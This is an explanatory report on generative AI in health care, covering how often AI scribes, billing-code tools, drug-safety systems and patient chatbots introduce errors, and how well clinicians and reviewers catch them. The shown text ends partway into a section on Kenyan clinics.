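# Generative AI in health care: who checks clinical notes, billing codes, drug-safety reports and chatbot advice

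## Which layers of health care use generative AI, and what counts as checking one?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content, usually in response to a typed or spoken request. In health care it is mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now use these models at four layers of health care, each a stage at which someone writes, interprets or acts on health information. The layers are the clinical note that records a consultation, the billing codes and payment claim based on it, the report of a suspected side effect sent to a drug company or regulator, and the advice a patient gets about a symptom.

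A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To write a note, it takes its instructions, the transcript of the consultation and what it has written so far, gives each possible next piece of text a probability, picks one, adds it and repeats. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. After the name of a tablet, "5 mg once daily" and "10 mg once daily" are both plausible continuations. If the doctor said "five" in the transcript, the first becomes much more likely, but a mumbled word or another dose mentioned a minute earlier can lead the model to write the second, and the wrong sentence will be as well formed as the right one. Content with no basis in the source is called a hallucination, and leaving out relevant content is called an omission. The review *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*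 (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that its behaviour can change after unannounced updates. Earlier test results may therefore no longer apply.

### How common it is

The best figures come from American hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year, which would have brought the total to just over half by the end of 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, found that the actual figure for 2025 was 77%. About 73% of hospitals had AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note.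 Another use was billing, where 45% had generative AI that produced or suggested codes from the patient's chart, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

These are percentages of hospitals, and a hospital can count as a user when only some of its doctors have the tool. Doctors themselves report lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, run in January and February 2026, 72% of doctors had at least one use of AI in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Only 30% used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for "billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes", a single answer option that doesn't separate notes from codes. In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003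 general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 14% used an AI scribe and 39% meant to start soon. These doctors were volunteers from an online network, so they may be keener on technology than most, and the survey is now more than a year old.

Data on the use of AI in drug safety are poor. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is a consensus report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working group drew on regulators, drug companies and universities. It found that much of the work with AI in pharmacovigilance (the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, chiefly after they are on sale) was still experimental. It could list only a handful of publicly described systems in routine use, for tasks such as spotting duplicate reports, and it noted that drug companies may largely rely on vendors' software that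 nobody has described. *AI in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), from the consultancy iVigee, reports that 56% of respondents were experimenting with AI or applying it, 38% were not using it, and 6% said it fully reshapes their operations, but it doesn't give the number of respondents. *The Growing Case For AI To Support Pharmacovigilance* (2026) puts the share of organisations that use AI to summarise safety cases at 7%, but doesn't show where the figure comes from. It was written by Sun, Li and Patel, who all work for Cencora, which sells services in this market. Both sets of figures are weak evidence, and they cover AI in general, not only generative AI.

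Surveys of the public provide much firmer evidence. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that 34% ever use chatbots for health, 25% to work out what is causing a symptom and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Some of these people are not also seeing a doctor. In a West Health and Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of those who had used AI for health information in the past month said they did not want to pay for a visit, and 14% said they could not.

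### One patient, four layers

Anna Brandt, an invented patient, is 58 and has high blood pressure. Her doctor starts her on a new tablet, 5 mg once a day, and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. With Anna's consent, an AI scribe runs during the visit. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, describes how such a tool records the conversation and turns it into a formatted draft in the electronic record for the clinician to review, edit and sign.

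Anna's draft lists the dose as 10 mg. Her doctor, the only professional who heard the conversation, reads the draft quickly and signs it. Anna still takes 5 mg, because the pharmacy works from the prescription. But anyone who later opens her record, such as a colleague covering for her doctor or a nurse handling a renewal, will take the 10 mg as fact and may act on it.

Software then takes the signed note and suggests codes, one for the diagnosis and another for the kind of visit. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) describes writing the note and assigning the codes as tasks a language model can do together. The doctor or a professional coder accepts the codes, the insurer interprets them and pays, and researchers may later use the pooled claims as data about patients. Anna's codes do not include her dose, so this error goes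 no further. But if the draft had listed an illness she had ten years ago as current, the insurer would have received a code for it as a present diagnosis, ordinarily without access to the conversation.

Three weeks later Anna's ankles swell. She phones the practice, and a nurse reports a suspected side effect to the drug's maker, copying the dose from the note. This creates an individual case safety report, a structured record of one patient's suspected reaction to a medicine. According to *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026), it has fixed fields, such as age, sex, suspected drug and outcome, and a free-text narrative. CIOMS lists the next steps as collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and transmission to other databases, including those of regulators. Suppose a language model does the data entry and correctly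 extracts 10 mg from the nurse's text. A drug-safety specialist compares the entry with that text and finds that they agree. The specialist then moves on to the causality assessment, judging how likely it is that the medicine caused the event, but does so using a dose Anna never took. The company and the regulator will act on that assessment, usually after looking at many such reports together.

The same evening, Anna asks a chatbot about her swollen ankles. She types in the dose from her visit note, which she can read online. The chatbot replies that swelling is a well-known effect of such tablets at higher doses and can wait until her next appointment. That may be good advice, but if the swelling came from a failing heart, it would be under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition needs. Anna interprets the reply and decides what to do. Her doctor may never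 hear of it. In the AMA survey, 29% of doctors said no patient had told them about using AI for health questions.

Scott and colleagues arrange the uses of generative AI in five phases of rising risk, with documentation in the first and self-triage by laypeople in the last. That order is sensible for each tool taken alone, but Anna's case shows that an error in a low-risk document can become the input to a higher-stakes decision. The drug-safety specialist did the job properly and still passed the wrong dose, because the text used for the check already contained it. Only the recording, the prescription or the two people who had been in the room could have exposed the mistake.

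### In the loop and on the loop

Companies and regulators often describe the safeguard against such errors as a human "in" or "on" the loop. CIOMS wrote its definitions for a field with legal duties. With a human in the loop, "the decision is the end result of a human-machine interaction". With a human on the loop, the machine "autonomously makes a decision or otherwise returns a ...", and a human then checks it. The report's glossary, which follows the European Commission's ethics guidelines, distinguishes the two by when a human can intervene. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, while a human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and while monitoring its operation. A third term, human in command, covers the power to decide whether to use the system at all and to override it.

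The two wordings do not quite match. Anna's doctor checked a result from a machine, which fits the first description of "on the loop". But no note entered the record without the doctor's signature, which the glossary calls "in the loop". It is more useful to say that a human is in the loop if a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop if the machine decides or returns a result by itself and a person checks it, case by case or by sample. By that test, Anna's doctor was in the loop, and an auditor who samples claims after payment is on the loop. No human was in or on the loop for her chatbot, unless its maker reviews conversations.

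In practice, people use these terms more loosely. iVigee applies "human-on-the-loop" to arrangements in which people keep the authority to decide, which most readers would call "human-in-the-loop". CIOMS acknowledges that the boundaries vary between sources. It describes a continuum from software that only prepares material for a human assessor to a nearly automatic system on which a human runs quality checks. A system that passes the cases it handles badly to a specialist, for example, falls between the two.

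Neither label guarantees that the person will notice an error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The CIOMS glossary includes in this both trusting an automated suggestion over correct information that contradicts it and paying too little attention to the output, especially when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A doctor with a full waiting room faces those competing demands. Fluent text makes errors harder to notice, because a reader can't rely on clumsy wording to reveal a hallucination.

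People miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. CIOMS warns that highly accurate systems may need special monitoring for this reason. If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and one draft in 400 has a wrong dose, the doctor will see about one such error a month, among hundreds of drafts with correct doses. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but the doctor is more likely to miss those that remain. Experiments with clinicians have begun to test whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of vigilance. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output because it was unexpected.

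### Six questions about a check

Since "a human reviews the output" can describe almost anything, it helps to ask six things about any check.

1. Who does it? A billing coder can recognise a code that the note does not support, but has little chance of recognising a dose that the doctor never spoke.
2. Are they independent? An external check comes from a person or body that neither built the tool nor gains from its output being accepted. A hospital reviewing codes that raise its own income does not qualify.
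3. Does the check come before or after the output has effect? An insurer can recover a payment. Nobody can recover a tablet that a patient has swallowed, though a late check may still protect the next patient.
4. Can they see the source? For a note, the source is the conversation. For Anna's drug-safety specialist it was a nurse's text that already contained the error.
5. What share of outputs do they see? Samples are good at finding common errors and bad at finding rare ones. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one.
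6. Can they stop or correct the output? Someone who may only log a problem for the next software update leaves the present patient where she was.

One such check is the doctor's signature on Anna's note. The doctor knows the patient and the drug, and so is about as well qualified as a checker can be. Although the doctor did not build the scribe, the check is not external, because the doctor saves time whenever a draft needs no changes. The doctor signs every note before it enters the record and has full power to correct or discard the draft.

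The remaining option is to check the note against its source, and how well that works depends on details that a hospital's policy may not mention. If the product keeps the recording, a doctor who has time and a reason to be suspicious can replay the sentence with the dose in it. Otherwise the source is the doctor's memory, which is fairly good if the doctor signs each note as the patient leaves. If the doctor signs the whole day's notes at seven in the evening, the "10 mg" in Anna's draft looks normal, and the doctor has to remember that morning's conversation after 19 others.

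## How accurate are AI-written clinical notes, and how much do clinicians change them before signing?

In a 2026 test of three commercial AI scribes, about one draft in three contained an error that a strict review confirmed. Under a lenient standard, nearly every draft in a sample contained one. Doctors who graded their own drafts at a Californian health system judged that about one in twenty could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Doctors in the same pilot typically changed about a tenth of the words. Researchers have mostly examined drafts, so they know much less about how many errors remain in signed notes.

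### From the conversation to the signature

A scribe's note goes through five steps (recording, transcription, drafting, review and signature), and Anna's 10 mg could have entered the note at more than one of them.

The doctor first starts a recording, often on a phone. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors in Stanford's emergency department record from the mobile app of the hospital's electronic record system. The microphone picks up only what people say aloud. If a doctor presses on a swollen ankle, feels fluid and says nothing, the recording won't include the finding. Maxim Topaz, who researches AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes systematically under-report such findings, along with nonverbal cues and worries patients mention only in passing.

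Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text and assigns each sentence to a speaker. It can confuse words that sound alike. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, gave the example of "do" and "don't" in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. In one draft, Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine. If the software picks the wrong speaker, a husband's illness can end up in his wife's history.

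In the third step, a language model writes the note from the transcript. Older dictation software only typed what a doctor chose to dictate. A scribe also interprets the conversation, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out, so it can omit or invent things even when the transcript is fully accurate. In one of Fox's consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb spica splint, immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". Another draft recorded a heart tracing as done when reception still had to book it. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, including one call in which the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. A likely reason is that clinical notes usually have an examination section, and a model trained on such notes is more likely to fill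 it with findings than to leave it empty.

At Stanford, the doctor receives the draft within minutes, divided into history, examination, results, and assessment and plan, then edits and signs it. Another section of the note has a statement that the doctor told the patient about the recording and reviewed the text, but it doesn't show how carefully the doctor reviewed it.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

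The most useful figures from real visits come from the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) covers 31 doctors who volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and graded 356 of the drafts on a short form. On the form, they reported four kinds of error and rated how much harm each could do if left in the note, on a scale from 0 to 5.

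Omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 64 notes (18%). Hallucinations appeared in 41 (11.5%). Another 33 (9.3%) contained what the team called accidental inclusions, which were things said in the visit that the draft recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person. Four notes (1.1%) showed possible bias against a vulnerable group. Doctors had no concerns about 242 notes (68%).

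Most of the errors were small. One draft reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, and another listed an anxiety medicine for the patient that the patient's spouse was taking. But 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error that the doctor rated 4 or 5, for serious or imminent risk. One of these said that a patient with ankle pain should start aspirin, which nobody had proposed. Another said that a patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. The team's headline figure is that the other 337 notes (94.7%) were free of significant errors. At an error rate of 5.3%, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about one potentially dangerous draft every day.

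The true rate may have been higher. The doctors graded from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, without comparing the draft with a transcript, so they couldn't report missing details that they had forgotten themselves. They were also early adopters grading their own visits, and most graded fewer notes than the team had asked for. However, the product dates from mid-2024, and AI scribes have changed since.

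A larger set of real visits is less informative. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, could leave inside the scribe's app. Out of 50,123 visits, 467 had a written comment. After the team removed comments unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication, such as wrong names, doses or instructions, and 9.5% concerned confusion over who had said what or who was in the room. These percentages can't be turned into an error rate, because doctors could correct a mistake without commenting on it. Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151.

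### A stricter count, and why the counts disagree

Fox and colleagues checked every draft against a full transcript, so their results don't depend on memory. They used 142 consultations, none with a real patient: 57 recordings of British GPs with actors, 45 American clinic visits from a research collection, and 40 that they wrote themselves. They replayed audio to two products and gave a third the transcript. The products generated 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. The lead author works at a company, Composo, but the study included none of the authors' own products.

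AI did most of the checking. One model read each note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for errors of any kind, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, under instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of those checked. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, 24.8% of notes had findings.

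The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. One draft halved the clinician's specified dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The second-largest group concerned invented identity details. When one patient's name was inaudible, the draft gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

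Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed samples of the findings without knowing what the models had decided. They agreed with 32 of the 33 surviving findings in their samples. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count misses many errors. To test how much the standard matters, Fox's team had one of the reviewing models assess 115 of the notes again under a less strict instruction, which was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, although the notes, transcripts and candidate errors were the same in both rounds.

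So an error rate means little unless you know how errors were counted. It is mostly coincidence that Taylor's doctors had concerns about roughly a third of their notes and Fox's strict panel also faulted roughly a third. The two teams' results are close on one narrower measure, the share of notes with an omission, at 18% and 15.4%.

Older tests found that omissions made up a much larger share of errors than Fox's 23%. In Biro and colleagues' *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five scribes in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), and 76% of the errors were omissions. Fox's figure is lower largely because the panel could easily confirm that a drug name was wrong but could usually find some argument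 that a missing fact didn't belong in the note. In that targeted search, the panel upheld 6.1% of the suspected omissions and 24.6% of the suspected inventions.

Anderson's team also found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, a much worse result than Taylor's. They used a different scale and simulated cases. Their graders also had a list of the key elements each note should contain, which Taylor's doctors did not have, and such a list makes gaps easier to find.

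### Are the notes that doctors write themselves any better?

Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI-written notes with clinicians' notes in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same audio recordings of five primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from AI, scored them on a 50-point scale for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

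The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* reports the widest gap for a patient with back pain in a noisy room, where the clinicians scored 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3. The scores were 42.2 and 34.8 when both speakers wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a nurse's call with a heart-failure patient. In the two cases with accented speakers, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

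The clinicians weren't writing in the middle of a clinic, which gave them an advantage they wouldn't have at work. The rating scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Such weak agreement could obscure a five-point gap, but it is a poor explanation for a 23-point gap. The more important limit is that Reddy's team scored unedited drafts. In practice, a doctor corrects the draft before signing it, and Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited note "that would actually go into the chart".

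A much smaller comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, came out the other way. Researchers scored 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, though slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs can't settle much, but the pattern is believable because busy doctors write short notes that leave things out, and the software's fuller notes have more room for errors.

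Notes written by clinicians also contain errors. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two research collections against the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note. The 31.3% came from a different procedure, so these figures don't show that AI scribes do better. Blease and colleagues, whose survey of British GPs found frequent corrections but mostly minor errors, cite American research in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. A fair assessment of a scribe would compare the signed note with the one the doctor would otherwise have written, but the existing studies can't show which is better.

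### How much doctors change

Taylor's team got editing figures for 960 of the pilot's notes from the scribe's vendor. The vendor counted the words each doctor added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the finished note. The median was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Doctors left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

Doctors varied widely in how much they edited, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty may explain some of this difference, since the median was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat notes and 8.3% for family practice notes, although the first figure comes from only 21 notes.

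These percentages are a poor measure of how carefully doctors check notes. Correcting "10 mg" to "5 mg" changes only 0.25% of a 400-word note, while rewriting three paragraphs for style could change 40% and leave the wrong dose in place. An unedited note may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it. Taylor's team did not report whether the drafts with serious errors were among those doctors left unedited, which would be the most useful comparison for a hospital. The editing rate is more useful for tracking change over time. If the share of unedited notes in a clinic rises from 15% to 40% while the software stays the same, its doctors have probably stopped reading closely.

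### Time saved and burnout

Hospitals buy AI scribes to reduce doctors' workload, and most of the better-designed studies measure whether they do. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months, one group had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another had access to Nabla, and a third worked as usual. The main outcome, time spent writing each note, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the tools in only about 30% of their visits, so the effect may well be larger in visits where they used them. Burnout and workload scores improved somewhat with both tools.

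The trial's only safety outcome was a set of survey questions. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. The survey could capture only errors that doctors noticed and remembered, so it would miss any they overlooked and left in the notes.

The other trial, by Afshar and colleagues, had well-being as its main outcome. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, 66 practitioners in two American states started using a scribe at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, while professional fulfilment barely changed. Practitioners spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes. They also worked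 half an hour less outside working hours, but this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the most extreme days. The trial also assessed the accuracy of diagnostic codes and the quality of notes, for which average scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. The summary lists no outcome for patient safety.

Larger studies without randomisation have found similar results. Rotenstein and colleagues, whose results appear in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with several thousand who did not. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, or less than a minute per patient for a doctor who sees 20. A review of 23 studies, described in *Beyond Time Saved*, found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but results varied widely and the studies were generally of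 low quality. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cautions that the most striking burnout figure, a drop from 51.9% of clinicians to 38.8%, comes from a project with no control group.

An evaluation by the National Health Service (NHS) in England, covering over 17,000 patient encounters, reported 23.5% more time in direct contact with patients, 8.2% shorter appointments, and two to three minutes saved per consultation, as quoted by Hassey and Gooch (2026) in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*.

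The gains to doctors are probably real, though smaller than advertised. But none of these figures separates the time doctors save by typing less from the time they save by checking less. Andrews told TechTarget that review time had replaced the time saved. In a small emergency department pilot listed in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, so in that pilot doctors had taken on part of the human scribe's work.

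### Errors that patients found

Some errors remain in notes after clinicians sign them. Healthwatch England, the official body that speaks for patients, began looking into AI scribes after people complained to its local branches about mistakes in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts sent in by the public. Several accounts describe errors that the patient noticed but the professional had missed. One patient, who worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

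*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, and the patient was informed of a disease that the test had not found. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a fourth case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

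Forty-four volunteered stories can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer of them than clinicians do. The stories do show that wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs have got past review and reached patients. Patients can't be relied on to catch these errors either. Nearly 90% of poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them. A patient can spot a drug she has never taken, but would need medical knowledge to see that a summary had reversed a test result.

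### The rules in England, and the signature as the main check

NHS England's guidance for staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the person who uses the scribe accountable for the accuracy of its notes. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported the new guidance in April. Users must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. They must tell patients about the scribe at the start of a session and respect a refusal, but they don't need explicit consent.

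NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also sets out duties for organisations. They should appoint a clinical safety officer, ask the supplier for evidence on errors and omissions, train staff, and regularly audit notes using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. These audits could catch patterns that no single doctor would see, such as a product that repeatedly records examinations that never took place.

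The national check on suppliers is lighter, which leaves much of the system dependent on the clinician's review of the draft. NHS England's registry listed 19 suppliers when it opened in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks that their paperwork is complete but does not endorse them. Fox and colleagues add that the British medicines regulator does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and that this position depends on the clinician's review.

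The clinician who was in the room is the obvious person to check the draft, and may also be the last person able to compare it with what was said. NHS England's guidance allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript once someone has signed the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but a later auditor can then check only whether the note makes sense, not whether it matches the conversation.

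### Why an omission is harder to spot than an invention

To catch an invented statement, a doctor has to read the draft attentively and ask whether the patient said it. An omission is harder to catch because there is no sentence to question. Suppose Anna had mentioned that penicillin once gave her a rash, and the draft contained nothing about allergies. Her doctor would have to remember the remark without any prompt and then notice that it was missing. Topaz makes the related point that the rest of the note still reads coherently. A doctor who does notice a gap also has to decide whether it matters, since a good note leaves out most of the conversation.

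AI models also have trouble spotting omissions, even when given the full transcript. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues took correct notes, made a second version of each with one planted error, and had AI models score both against the transcript. The models gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design, when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but their more sensitive method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

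The gap between catching omissions and catching other errors may be smaller for people. The companion paper cites an experiment with planted errors in which reviewing doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. That weakens the claim that omissions are always harder for a clinician to catch, though a doctor who reviews the note hours later may have forgotten the remark about penicillin.

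To write a note from scratch, a doctor has to review the visit and decide what was important. Hassey and Gooch, two British doctors, worry that AI scribes take away such moments of clinical thinking. Reading a finished draft takes less effort because its topics are already chosen. A doctor could restore some of that effort by jotting down the main points of the visit before opening the draft, then looking for each one in it. Roughly the same method helped the software.

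## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts and advice?

Clinicians often miss errors in AI drafts and advice. When researchers planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of them. In a study of an AI tool for skin disease, doctors who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the tool offered a wrong one. At a group of Kenyan clinics, more than half of a language model's potentially harmful recommendations ended up, wholly or partly, in the final record. Clinicians still usually do better with AI help than without it, so average scores can hide these failures.

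### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems have a language model draft the reply. A clinician reads the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it. The draft should be easier to check than a scribe's note, because the clinician can compare it with the patient's message and record and doesn't have to remember a conversation.

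In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues, who compare the result with their own tests of AI reviewers, report that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the false statements. The rest would have reached the patient. Doctors in a simulation may take less care than usual because they know nobody will act on the reply, but they also have no other patients waiting.

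The drafts save little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research from New York University in which clinicians answered about 20 seconds faster with a draft, but reviewing and editing the draft might cancel that gain. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, reported in *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, found that drafts could add editing work. A doctor who checks every dose in a draft against the record may therefore save no time by using it.

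Doctors who edit an AI draft don't necessarily check it for errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed others by telling the model what to revise. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, which a doctor can do without noticing a false statement elsewhere in the answer. Telling the model what to revise took less effort than direct editing but introduced new errors.

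### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Several trials have deliberately shown doctors wrong diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

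That average covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent the lower scores.

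An older experiment on mammograms, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience also helped in other studies covered by the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*.

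Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI assistant without copying it, because a difficult case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, some with an AI assistant on screen and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The assistant can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points, and with so few doctors even that difference could be due to chance. With the assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. The authors' affiliations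 include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The way a model presents its advice also seems to affect whether clinicians catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. Some received only GPT-4's diagnosis, some a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, and some a step-by-step explanation. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list agreed with it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figure was 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone and 30% with the step-by-step explanation. A list of alternatives may make the advice look exhaustive. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so these rates don't compare responses to the same errors.

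### What happened in working clinics

Experiments with written cases leave out the patient, the queue and the clinician's responsibility for the result. The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. In 2024 they could press a button in the electronic record to get GPT-4o's advice on the current case.

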